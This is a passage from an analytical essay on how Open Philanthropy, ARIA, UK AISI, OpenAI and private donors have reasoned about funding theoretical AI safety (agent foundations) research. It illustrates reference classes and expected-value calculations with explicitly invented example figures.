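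Later developments probably lower Dewey's figures. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the neural networks of 2017. Today's far more capable systems are still neural networks. Developers also train them on human writing and human feedback, a rough version of the rival approach, though this does not yet make them reliably safe. Someone who accepted Dewey's reasoning in 2017 should now give agent foundations less than 10%, unless they have come to doubt that the rival approach will work.

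The 10% is the chance of significant help if the theory matures, so a funder can't use it as the chance that a grant will succeed. If the theory had a 20% chance of maturing, the chance of significant help would be 2%, and any single grant would deserve only part of the credit.

Dewey still wanted some of this research to continue, because few other funders would pay for it and more work might reveal whether he had underestimated it. He thought other safety research was better at attracting people who understood machine learning. He considered MIRI's size at the time about right and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

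### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy reconsidered in less than two years. In October 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, more in total than the $3 million over two years that it had decided against in 2016.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said that they were interested in AI safety and that a close advisor and the machine learning community in general both rated them as outstanding. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical on balance, but it was now much more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

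A funder who asks enough experts will eventually find one who is enthusiastic. If each of 13 reviewers had an independent 10% chance of being very impressed, there would be a 75% chance that at least one was (1 − 0.9¹³). However, this reviewer had seen a better result than those in the four papers the outside reviewers read in 2016, so the earlier opinions don't count against the new one.

The review was better evidence of technical quality than of usefulness. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had doubted both the pace of MIRI's progress and the relevance of its agenda to safety. An outstanding researcher's praise for logical induction was a good reason to reconsider MIRI's progress. It was weaker evidence about whether AI developers would ever need the theory, and Open Philanthropy reported no new precedent for developers needing such a theory.

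Open Philanthropy also worried less about what the grant would signal. In 2016 it had made few other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. By late 2017 it had made several more. This reason for a larger grant was unrelated to how likely MIRI's research was to succeed.

Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on its general policy of providing no more than half of an organization's money, so that no grantee would depend too heavily on one funder. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. MIRI had to show that it could raise the other half elsewhere.

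### Grants set by committee

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had changed how it chose the size of its grants to MIRI and several other large organizations, because its staff had found it hard to understand each organization well enough to set an amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes the new method, in which staff and trusted outside advisors read material from the organizations, discussed it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

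Averaging lets one enthusiastic member raise the size of a grant. If three members want to give an organization $1 million, $1 million and $7 million, it gets $3 million, although a majority wanted $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging partly to leave room for individual judgment, in keeping with hits-based giving. But outsiders can't tell from a grant's size what the members disagreed about, or whether any of them had a success rate in mind.

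In 2019 the committee set a two-year grant of $2,652,500, including money that Open Philanthropy added in November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that the basic pros and cons looked much the same as before. In 2020 the committee set a two-year grant of $7,703,750, and Open Philanthropy's page for that grant gives the same explanation. Neither page includes a new assessment of MIRI's research.

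MIRI (2020) reported that the new grant, together with the rest of the 2019 money, came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That was above the usual limit of half. About $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders supplied the money.

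| General support grant | Amount | Average per year | Main influence on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Doubts about the research, and a wish to signal limited support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | $1,250,000 | One expert's review, and half of MIRI's expected needs |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | $1,326,250 | Average of committee votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | $3,851,875 | Average of committee votes |

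Open Philanthropy made two smaller grants through MIRI for other purposes. One was $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, and the other was $100,000 for AI Impacts to research strategic questions.

### What moved the money

Reference classes had their clearest effect in 2016. Comparing MIRI with a graduate student supported the view that it had made limited progress. That comparison and the advisors' doubts about relevance helped keep the grant well below $1.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy still made a grant because of trust, neglectedness and field-building. It did not say how much weight it gave each reason, so nobody can calculate what it would have given with a different reference class.

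Open Philanthropy's average annual grant to MIRI grew nearly eightfold from 2016 to 2020. A single expert's opinion and then a committee's judgment led to the increases. Open Philanthropy described the basic case for MIRI in much the same way throughout, and it did not report finding a more encouraging class of past research. The expert and the committee may have implicitly compared MIRI's work with other research, but the published pages don't describe any such comparisons.

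The later grants are also a poor guide to how much Open Philanthropy valued agent foundations. They were general support, and by then most of MIRI's effort was going into newer, largely private projects. The committee had to rely heavily on its trust in MIRI's staff, and Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated such organizations. A donor would have been wrong to take the $7.7 million as a sign that experts had become confident in agent foundations.

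## How have other funders reasoned?

Governments, AI companies and private donors also pay for theoretical AI safety research. They have published less of their reasoning than Open Philanthropy did about MIRI, and few name a reference class, so readers often have to infer it from the funders' examples.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and rockets

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research, makes the most explicit comparison. Its £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, set out to develop safety guarantees like those ARIA says people "have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation".

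In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple justifies the program by arguing that an AI system may encounter situations no human has experienced, where its test scores are a poor guide to what it will do. For example, some AI systems that play the board game Go far better than any human misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones, and a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit this weakness and beat them. A mathematical proof could cover situations that nobody thought to test, but fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mention proof or similar methods.

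The Go example supports the case against ordinary benchmarks more than the case for proof, because researchers found the blind spot by testing, using a second program trained to search for weaknesses. A proof also covers only what is in its model of the world. Dalrymple expects people to eventually build models that capture everything human flourishing depends on, including social life, which is a far more demanding assumption than cryptographers make. He concedes that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, and hopes to verify its solutions to particular tasks instead.

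Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research uses nearly the same reference class. It argues that people trust nuclear plants and orbital rockets because of "validated theories" rather than direct trial and error. But engineers validated those theories by experiment, and they still had accidents when a theory left something out. In 1954, two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight because their designers had underestimated metal fatigue. Reactors and aircraft are good precedents for theory that engineers can test, but agent foundations researchers rarely test their theories. These examples are also technologies that people came to trust, so the class has the same survivorship bias as Rowlett's list of useful mathematics.

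ARIA has two other precedents closer to its own work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) cites HACMS, a US military research program that showed about a decade ago that mathematical verification could make software much more secure. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann compares the ARIA program's most ambitious goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, a mathematical theory of how to organize data that led to the database language SQL.

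Both are successes for theory, but neither the HACMS researchers nor Codd had to begin by working out what their subject was. The HACMS researchers could already say exactly what a piece of software does, and Codd wrote for companies that already had databases and found them hard to use. Both successes are therefore better precedents for ARIA's proof-checking tools than for a theory of agents.

### Why ARIA spent more on mathematics as AI sped up

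Fast progress in AI led MIRI's leaders to part with their theory team. ARIA responded to the same progress by putting more money into mathematics. In November 2025 Dalrymple explained that he had canceled a plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team because he now expected AI companies to develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the program, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs.

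ARIA also gave up one part of its original plan, building support for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI systems act only within proven safety limits. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The program now begins with cybersecurity, partly because results come faster there.

ARIA can justify the extra spending partly because it expects to have users among AI companies, whereas agent foundations has no such users. Dalrymple says these companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, such as writing code with proofs that a program can check.

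ARIA does fund some agent foundations researchers. Its web page *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 smaller projects outside the main program, with budgets of up to £500,000 each. The recipients include CORAL (Kosoy's group), Dovetail, and Martin Biehl, whose project is about combining two ways of describing a system, as a physical object and as something with beliefs and goals. These three could receive at most £1.5 million in total. ARIA presents all 15 projects as ways to verify, understand and control AI, so it presumably justifies them by the same comparison with safety engineering.

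### The Alignment Project and cryptography

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The fund had £27 million from governments, companies and charities, and its topics include complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and cryptography. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. UK AISI lists the most theoretical topics first in *Our priority research areas*, but warns applicants not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance.

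UK AISI doesn't name a reference class, but two of its advisers give reasons that imply cryptography. On UK AISI's website, Shafi Goldwasser, who defined secure encryption with Silvio Micali in 1982, calls provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" for AI because AI is an attractive target for attacks. Andrea Lincoln of Boston University says they are appropriate when a solution has to withstand optimization pressure, meaning a system's persistent search for whatever scores best.

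Cryptography's record supports Goldwasser's reason more directly than Lincoln's, because an AI system's own training or planning can create optimization pressure, just as an outside attacker can.

The funded projects extend well beyond cryptography. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which might make its results easier to predict. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

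Ben Van Roy's project, *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, comes close to agent foundations. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, it will model how a training process can produce a catastrophically dangerous system. Van Roy starts from training, whereas most agent foundations researchers start from an ideal agent. These few examples give an idea of the fund's range, but not of how much money it gave to theory.

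*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the British government was planning a second round when it announced the grants in February 2026. UK AISI expected to open it that summer. A later notice in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason, so the change is not evidence that the first round disappointed anyone. But a researcher whose theory may take ten years to develop can't count on this fund to pay for it.

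### A hedge against today's methods

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company is well placed to do research that needs its own models and large amounts of computing power. OpenAI wants independent researchers to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" that would matter even if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected.

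The case for this depends mostly on the research being uncorrelated with other safety work. Suppose ten safety projects all rely on one training method, and there is a 30% chance that the method will stop working on more capable models. If it does, all ten will fail, and so would an eleventh project of the same kind, so adding one would not reduce the risk of being left with nothing. Adding a theory that doesn't rely on the method, and has only a 2% chance of working, would reduce that risk slightly, from 30% to 29.4% (0.3 × 0.98).

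OpenAI gives no precedent, but it says that fundamental breakthroughs could change the problem. This implies a comparison with earlier changes in AI, such as the move from logic to neural networks. But a theory that doesn't depend on current methods can still be useless with later ones. Non-monotonic logic, for example, did not depend on neural networks, and it was little help to the people who built them. A funder who accepts OpenAI's argument still needs a reason to believe in the 2%.

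OpenAI also left the choice of projects to UK AISI, which judged applications partly on feasibility and actionability. These criteria probably favor research with a clear route to use, so some of OpenAI's money for blue-sky research may have funded more practical work. The AI Safety Fund was more practical still, asking for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, testing AI agents and AI-generated content. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes 11 grantees who shared more than $5 million.

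The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar argument for diversity as a private donor, nine years before the Alignment Project began. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), he wrote that no research agenda had convinced him, including MIRI's, so he wanted a portfolio of them. Other approaches were growing quickly, so MIRI's made up a shrinking share of the field.

Cotton-Barratt also thought that other safety groups were short of researchers rather than money, whereas MIRI had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed, with little confidence, that this favored MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for donors, compared with people deciding where to work. A factor that large could outweigh a big difference in success rates. The factor is probably smaller now, because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) considers both money and talent bottlenecks for technical safety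 research in general.

### How Open Philanthropy ranked theory in 2025

In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and planned to spend about $40 million. It marked eight areas as favorites and three as areas where it would set a high bar. In a separate guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) explains what it wanted from theorists.

| Theoretical topic | Rank | What Open Philanthropy asked for |
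|---|---|---|
| Estimating the chance of rare misbehavior | Star | Preferably, test cases where ordinary sampling can confirm the estimate |
| How training shapes what a network learns | No mark | Claims that real networks don't commonly violate |
| The nature of agency and intelligence | Dagger | A strong record on hard philosophical problems, and preferably experiments |
| New agendas for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | A strong case that the main problems are tractable |

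The starred topic is theoretical but has an exact question, which is how to estimate the probability of a rare, disastrous behavior from an AI model's internal workings, without waiting to observe it. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. A developer who samples 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but if users have ten million conversations, it will happen about ten times. Researchers can check an estimation method on events that are common enough to count.

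Agency research is part of a broader area, conceptual clarity about AI risk, which Open Philanthropy wrote "has historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It added that progress on agency had been extremely difficult and disconnected from real AI systems, partly because researchers were studying systems that did not yet exist. The reference class here is the field's own history. Open Philanthropy suggested that researchers could test ways of identifying agents in simulated worlds where something like agency emerges.

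The dagger is weaker evidence against the topic than it looks. Open Philanthropy used the same sentence about intellectual appeal for an engineering topic, designing AI models that are easier to understand. It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. That gives Open Philanthropy good reason to be cautious, but a funder with more expertise might reasonably set a lower bar.

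Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains that more capable AI had made safety experiments more tractable, and that a lack of useful research paradigms was no longer among the main bottlenecks. Much of agent foundations is a search for a paradigm, so his explanation suggests there is less need for that work.

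But the 2025 guide said that Open Philanthropy was "extremely far from certain" that existing approaches would be enough for superintelligence, and that a lack of conceptual progress might be holding back new approaches. This is compatible with Berger's statement if Berger was thinking mainly of AI systems close to today's. A funder more worried about superintelligence would have more reason to fund theory.

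Berger also argues that early bets compound. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time and says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a good precedent for funding a small field early, but MATS succeeded at training people, and a funder can observe that within a few years. The reference class should also include early grants that looked unpromising and stayed that way.

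### Donors who trust their own judgment

Open Philanthropy's advisers compared MIRI's output in 2016 with that of an unsupervised graduate student. Cotton-Barratt called the comparison "bemusingly unfair" and said his own reference class was mathematics PhD students at Oxford. He thought MIRI's output might match that of the most talented of them. So both sides used graduate students as their reference class but chose different groups of students. Cotton-Barratt also gave MIRI more credit for turning vague problems into technical ones.

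Even so, Cotton-Barratt did not think his overall position was far from Open Philanthropy's. An Open Philanthropy employee, a former MIRI executive who had no part in the grant, commented that he had donated to MIRI for similar reasons.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, offered a different reference class in the comments. She placed AI safety among sciences in the early stage described by the historian Thomas Kuhn, when researchers do not agree on foundations. In that stage, a good idea might take years to become clear enough for outsiders to recognize its value, though many ideas that look promising turn out not to be. She concluded that researchers in such fields need secure funding and freedom from constant evaluation. She expected this to waste more money in a typical case but to make the rare successes more useful.

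Kuhn's best-known examples, such as optics before Isaac Newton, are fields that eventually became successful sciences. Astrology also had competing schools for centuries but never became one. Salamon's argument explains why a promising field might look unproductive, but an unpromising one would look much the same. Cotton-Barratt agreed with most of Salamon's argument but wanted researchers to work harder at explaining themselves. He had seen MIRI's staff repeatedly fail to convey an idea and then succeed more than a year later. He had also come to see how decision theory could matter for AI safety, after believing it largely irrelevant.

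Richard Ngo's *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) relies even more on personal judgment. Ngo, the AI safety researcher who named realism about rationality, gave away about $460,000, including $100,000 that the funding platform Manifund had entrusted to him. At first he tried to donate on behalf of the AI safety community, but he then decided to bet on his own research taste. He thought this was the best way to get outsized returns because he controlled only a tiny part of the community's money and had unusual views.

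Ngo counts three of his donations as bets of this kind. They total $200,000 and went to the Alignment of Complex Systems group, to Janus, who studies how AI models behave, and to Sahil, a researcher with an ambitious vision for the future of AI. Only $20,000 went explicitly to agent foundations, for conferences. In a comment on Manifund, Ngo wrote that "there's a lot of progress waiting to be made" in the field.

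Ngo appears to use his own experience of which people he has productive discussions with as his reference class. That experience could reveal things that a success rate calculated by an outsider would miss. But good conversations are only an early sign, and Ngo can't yet know how often they lead to research that makes AI safer. The approach makes more sense for a small donor than for a large one, since others will fund the more conventional projects.

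Donors with similar fears can choose to fund different work. In *Where I am donating in 2025* (2025), the donor supports policy work in the hope of a global ban on superintelligent AI that lasts until someone proves it safe.

### Long shots and unread papers

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), makes the most direct case for long shots. SFF distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) expects that agent foundations work will typically make too little progress to matter, but he thinks it is worth trying because few people work on it and real progress would be extremely valuable. He would also prefer future AI to use an architecture that is easier to control than today's language models.

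He worries most about people "doing decision theory into the void", where nobody reads their papers or acts differently because of them. He has the same worry about FOCAL, Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which studies cooperation between AI agents. He writes that the Topos Institute's mathematics for AI safety "likely amounts to nothing", but that the potential benefit is high and the potential harm is low. He considers CORAL worth continuing even if its progress is disappointing, and says he lacks the time to examine such theoretical questions himself.

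Mowshowitz doesn't name a reference class. His reasoning resembles Karnofsky's hits-based giving, and his worry that research will be ignored suggests a comparison with academic papers that nobody uses. The two comparisons are compatible, since most papers could go unused while one changes a field. But he gives no probabilities, so donors can't tell from his argument which long shots are too unlikely to fund.

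He also warns donors about adverse selection. Other funders have probably already supported the opportunities that are easiest to recognize, and have often rejected the recognizable ones that remain. A donor should therefore ask why nobody else has funded a project. If other funders haven't heard of it, it may be a bargain. Agent foundations as a field is not an overlooked bargain, because Open Philanthropy had studied it closely and still had doubts, but individual researchers might be.

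SFF's evaluators have little time to study success rates. Mowshowitz reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that SFF expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, and that the 2026 round had over 200 applications, which leaves about nine minutes for each. He spends longer, sometimes several times as long, but still feels short of time. Evaluators therefore probably have to rely on reputation, advice from people they trust, and what they remember from earlier rounds.

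Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, lets evaluators ignore applications outside the areas they know, so an agent foundations proposal may get a more careful reading. But the evaluators who choose to read it are likely to already like the field, so their enthusiasm would be weaker evidence than that of a randomly chosen expert.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, mostly to individuals working on risks from AI. In the 2025 post, Mowshowitz saw "at least a decent hit rate" in its past grants, but wondered whether additional grants would do as well as the average one. Any funder who uses a base rate should ask the same question. If 30 of a fund's 100 grants succeeded, its success rate was 30%. But if 25 of those successes were among the 50 grants it liked best, the other 50 had a success rate of only 10%, and the next grant will probably be more like those 50.

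### How much of the money reaches agent foundations

Theory in general now gets substantial funding, but little of it goes to agent foundations. The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution.

| Source of money | Period | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety |
| SFF | 2025 | $34 million | Mostly AI safety, including policy |
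| Alignment Project | First grants, February 2026 | £27 million ($36 million) | Theory and experiments |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2024 to 2027 | £59 million ($79 million) | Mathematical tools and applications |
| ARIA, 15 smaller projects | Active in 2026 | Up to £7.5 million ($10 million) | Mathematics for AI safety |
| Lightcone Commons | First round, 2026 | About $20 million planned | Any cause |

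The SFF figure comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, which puts the AI safety share at 86%. Adding up the table would be misleading because the funders' figures cover different periods and define their categories differently. For 2024, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million of Open Philanthropy's grants as technical alignment and oversight, while Coefficient Giving puts its technical AI safety spending that year at $46 million. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

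The agent foundations grants that are easy to identify for 2025 total at most $2.1 million. They are ARIA's three projects, at up to $2 million in total, Ngo's $20,000 for conferences, and $79,000 from SFF for a project called Algorithm Design, which appears in Longterm Wiki's copy of SFF's grant list. As a rough estimate, that total equals 1% of the approximately $187 million that Coefficient Giving and SFF together spent on AI safety that year. This count is incomplete, but even tripling it would raise the figure to only about 3%.

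The field might not be able to use much more money. Mowshowitz's 2025 post sorts organizations into broad bands by how much funding they need. Leaving out Topos, which has wider interests, the six groups he lists under mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations would need between $1 million and $8.5 million in total. Coefficient Giving could meet even the higher figure with less than 6% of what it spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

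Mowshowitz expects a surge of donations from people who can sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and fears that by default much of it will go to safe choices that are easy to explain. Berger warned in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving's spending on AI might not grow dramatically that year, because it would prioritize longer-term growth if it had to choose.

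## How much does the reference class change the expected value of a grant?

A success rate is only one of the numbers a funder needs. A sound theory of agents could arrive after developers have built the machines it describes, or another method could make it unnecessary. A funder can combine these possibilities in one formula:

Expected value = M × A × T × N × V − C

- M is how much the grant raises the chance that the theory matures, meaning that researchers settle its definitions and prove its main theorems.
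- A is the chance that a mature theory applies to the AI systems people build.
- T is the chance that it arrives in time.
- N is the chance that nothing else has made it redundant.
- V is the value of success, and C is the cost of the grant.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Dewey's 10% credence from 2017 covers only A and N together, so anyone who uses it still has to estimate M and T.

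No single reference class informs every factor.

| Factor | Most useful record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theory matures | Agent foundations itself, and pure mathematics | Time spent looking for definitions |
| Theory applies | Earlier formal theories of AI, and cryptography | Forgotten attempts |
| Arrives in time | Lags of theories built ahead of their use | Research done to a deadline |
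| Not redundant | Logic-based AI, which lost ground to probability and then to neural networks | Rivals nobody has invented yet |
| Value of success | None | A past theory with comparable stakes |

A funder can easily count the same factor twice. In the medical study of 101 promising findings, 5% reached licensed use within about 20 years, so that rate already includes a deadline. If uses arrive at a constant rate after an average of 30 years, only half of them arrive within 20 years, and the eventual rate is about 10%. A funder who needs results in three years should start from the 10% rather than the 5%. Likewise, NIST's 7% already allows for some redundancy, because NIST turned down some sound schemes.

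### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A funder is considering a $1 million grant to a small team that wants to develop one narrow theory, such as a definition of an agent that does not resist being switched off. Nobody else would do the work, so M is the chance that the theory matures. Success is worth $1 billion to the funder. The chance that the theory arrives in time is 10%, and the chance that nothing else makes it redundant is 50%.

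The other two chances depend on the reference class.

| Reference class | Matures | Applies | Both | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | $250,000 | −$750,000 |
| Cryptography | 50% | 20% | 10% | $5 million | $4 million |
| Earlier formal theories of AI | 20% | 5% | 1% | $500,000 | −$500,000 |

For cryptography, the benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $5 million, which is 20 times the benefit for pure mathematics. The grant breaks even if the chance of both maturing and applying is 2%, so it is worth making if the funder uses cryptography as the reference class, but not if they use either of the others.

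The 10% is slightly above the share of schemes that NIST selected, and the 0.5% is within the range consistent with the record of pure mathematics. The 1% for earlier formal theories of AI is little more than a guess.

### Averaging over the classes

A funder who can't choose among the classes might average them. With equal weights, the average success rate is (0.5% + 10% + 1%) / 3, or 3.8%, and the grant is worth about $900,000 more than it costs. But cryptography accounts for 87% of that average (10 of the 11.5 points). If the funder cuts its weight to 10% and splits the rest equally between the other two classes, the average falls to about 1.7% and the grant is worth roughly $160,000 less than it costs. The grant breaks even when cryptography's weight is about 14%.

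The other two rates have little effect on the average. If the true rate for pure mathematics were anywhere between 0.25% and 1%, the equally weighted average would stay between 3.75% and 4%. The same relative error in the rate for cryptography would put the average anywhere between 2.2% and 7.2%. Most of the time spent studying reference classes should therefore go to checking whether the comparison with cryptography is fair.

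This depends on what the weights mean. If a one-third weight is the funder's credence that the project will turn out like a typical cryptography project, ordinary averaging is correct. If the three rates are instead treated as rough measurements of the same unknown rate, each wrong by some factor, it makes more sense to multiply them and take the cube root. That gives 1.7% even with equal weights, and the grant would fail. Ordinary averaging seems more suitable here because the classes differ in identifiable ways, such as whether researchers agree on a definition of success, and the funder doesn't know which of these features the new project will share.

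The weights can also vary between grants. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. They want to define safety exactly and design systems with guarantees that people can analyze before release. They expect to develop definitions and designs together, since a new design may reveal the right concept and a proof of impossibility may show that a problem needs restating. A funder could reasonably give cryptography more weight for this group than for a team still working out what an agent is. But the founders are prominent because their earlier definitions succeeded, so the funder should also ask how often other cryptographers' definitions have succeeded.

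### A class with no successes

Dewey found no complete axiomatic theory of AI that had succeeded in practice. The earlier estimate of 25% after his two examples came from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of success of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures.

If the funder included that 25% in the equally weighted average, the result would be 11.8%, and the class with no successes would account for 70% of it. This absurd result arises because Laplace's rule initially treats every success rate as equally likely, so a research program with no record starts with a 50% chance of success.

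A more sensible starting point is a low rate that changes slowly with evidence. For example, a funder who expects a 5% success rate could treat that as equivalent to having seen one success in 20 earlier attempts. After *n* further failures the estimate is 1/(*n* + 20), which is 4.5% after two failures and 2.5% after twenty. The estimate would reach the 1% in the worked example only after 80 failures. Nobody has a list of 80 attempts, so a funder who uses 1% is relying mostly on a pessimistic starting point, which may be justified but which the funder should state.

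### When successes are worth different amounts

In the worked example, every success is worth $1 billion, but the kind of success to expect depends on the reference class. Cryptographers usually produced narrow definitions for particular threats. The rare successes of pure mathematics, such as Riemann's geometry, sometimes changed a whole science.

Suppose a narrow definition is worth $100 million and a general theory of agents is worth $5 billion. Before allowing for time and redundancy, the expected value is $10 million using the cryptography class (10% × $100 million) and $25 million using pure mathematics (0.5% × $5 billion). The class with the lowest success rate has the highest expected value, so a funder who ranks grants by their chance of success can get the order wrong. This is another form of aysja's argument from Altair's essay.

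A general theory will probably take longer, though. If the narrow definition has an average lag of 15 years and the general theory one of 100 years, their chances of arriving within three years are 18% and 3%. With a 50% chance of avoiding redundancy, the expected benefits are $900,000 and $375,000, so cryptography again has the higher expected benefit, but both are below the $1 million cost. A funder who raises the value of success because the theory is ambitious should therefore also lower the chance that it arrives in time.

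### Can huge stakes justify any chance?

Preventing a catastrophe would be worth far more than $1 billion. If the funder valued success at $10 trillion, the grant would look excellent with any of the three classes, and even with much worse ones. Critics call this a trick that could justify almost anything. Karnofsky and MIRI's leaders rejected this reasoning in 2012, but using the formula seems to encourage it.

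High stakes can justify a larger total budget for AI safety, but they don't help a funder choose between two projects that might prevent the same disaster. That choice depends on each project's chance of success, and so on the reference class. With a 10% weight on cryptography, the grant has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of leading to success (1.7% × 10% × 50%). If a $1 million experiment has a 1 in 500 chance of the same benefit, it is the better grant whether success is worth $1 billion or $10 trillion.

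Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. Suppose 10,000 proposals each have a one in a million chance of success, and the funder overestimates 1% of them by a factor of a thousand. Those 100 proposals will appear to have a one in a thousand chance, so a funder who picks the most promising proposals will choose only from the overestimated ones. Past cases, if the funder can find any, can reveal some of these mistakes.

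A theory could also do harm by giving developers false confidence or helping them build more capable agents. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, the funder may be able to argue that serious harm is less likely than that. If the chance is one in a billion, nobody can make that comparison, so the funder doesn't know whether the expected value is positive. Most estimates for agent foundations are well above one in a billion, so its supporters don't need the argument from tiny probabilities.

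### A small grant that buys information

A grant can be worthwhile for what it teaches the funder, even if the research is unlikely to succeed. This value of information comes entirely from better decisions later, so it is zero if the funder would do the same thing whatever the result.

The funder who gives cryptography a 10% weight would lose about $1.6 million on average by making ten grants like the one in the example, at a total cost of $10 million. The funder could first spend $500,000 on a NIST-style contest for definitions and counterexamples. The contest would succeed if a definition survived for a year and researchers outside the field started using it. Suppose the chance of success is 60% if agent foundations really is like cryptography and 10% if it isn't.

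1. The contest succeeds with probability 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10%, or 15%.
2. After a success, the weight on cryptography rises from 10% to 40% (6 points out of 15).
3. The average success rate is then 4.45%, and each $1 million grant gains about $1.2 million after its cost.
4. Ten such grants gain about $12 million. Multiplied by the 15% chance of getting that far, this is worth about $1.8 million.

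The funder gains about $1.3 million after paying for the contest, so a small grant can make sense when a large one does not. Dewey gave a similar reason for continuing some agent foundations research.

The contest would also take a year. If the funder has only three years, the later grants have two, and their chance of succeeding in time falls from 10% to 6.4%. The gain from the plan then shrinks to about $140,000. A funder with a short deadline should therefore run tests quickly or make some of the later grants before the test results are in.

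The funder would learn much less from an ordinary theory grant than from this contest. To get the value of information, the funder has to design the grant so that something observable could go wrong.

### Adding a deadline

The 10% chance of arriving in time comes from a simple model in which a successful theory takes an average of 30 years to reach use and, until it does, has the same chance of doing so each year. The chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/30), or 9.5% for three years. The 30-year average is longer than the measured lags for cryptography and shorter than most of the famous lags for pure mathematics.

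If AI made the whole process ten times faster, the average lag would be three years and the chance of arriving in time would rise to 63%. This would increase the expected benefit more than sixfold, whereas raising the weight on cryptography from 10% to one third would slightly more than double it. A funder who has chosen a reference class may therefore still be far from a decision.

Forecasters have recently become much more confident that AI will speed up research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

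Using a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made overall AI progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is much less than tenfold. If the same speed-up applied to agent foundations, the chance of arriving within three years would be 16%. It may not apply, because AI developers can run an experiment and see a score, which is harder in agent foundations. In *llms in math 2026* (2026), a mathematician estimates that language models speed up his or her research by at most about 15%, mainly because the mathematician still has to understand the mathematics. That would raise the three-year chance only from 9.5% to 11%.

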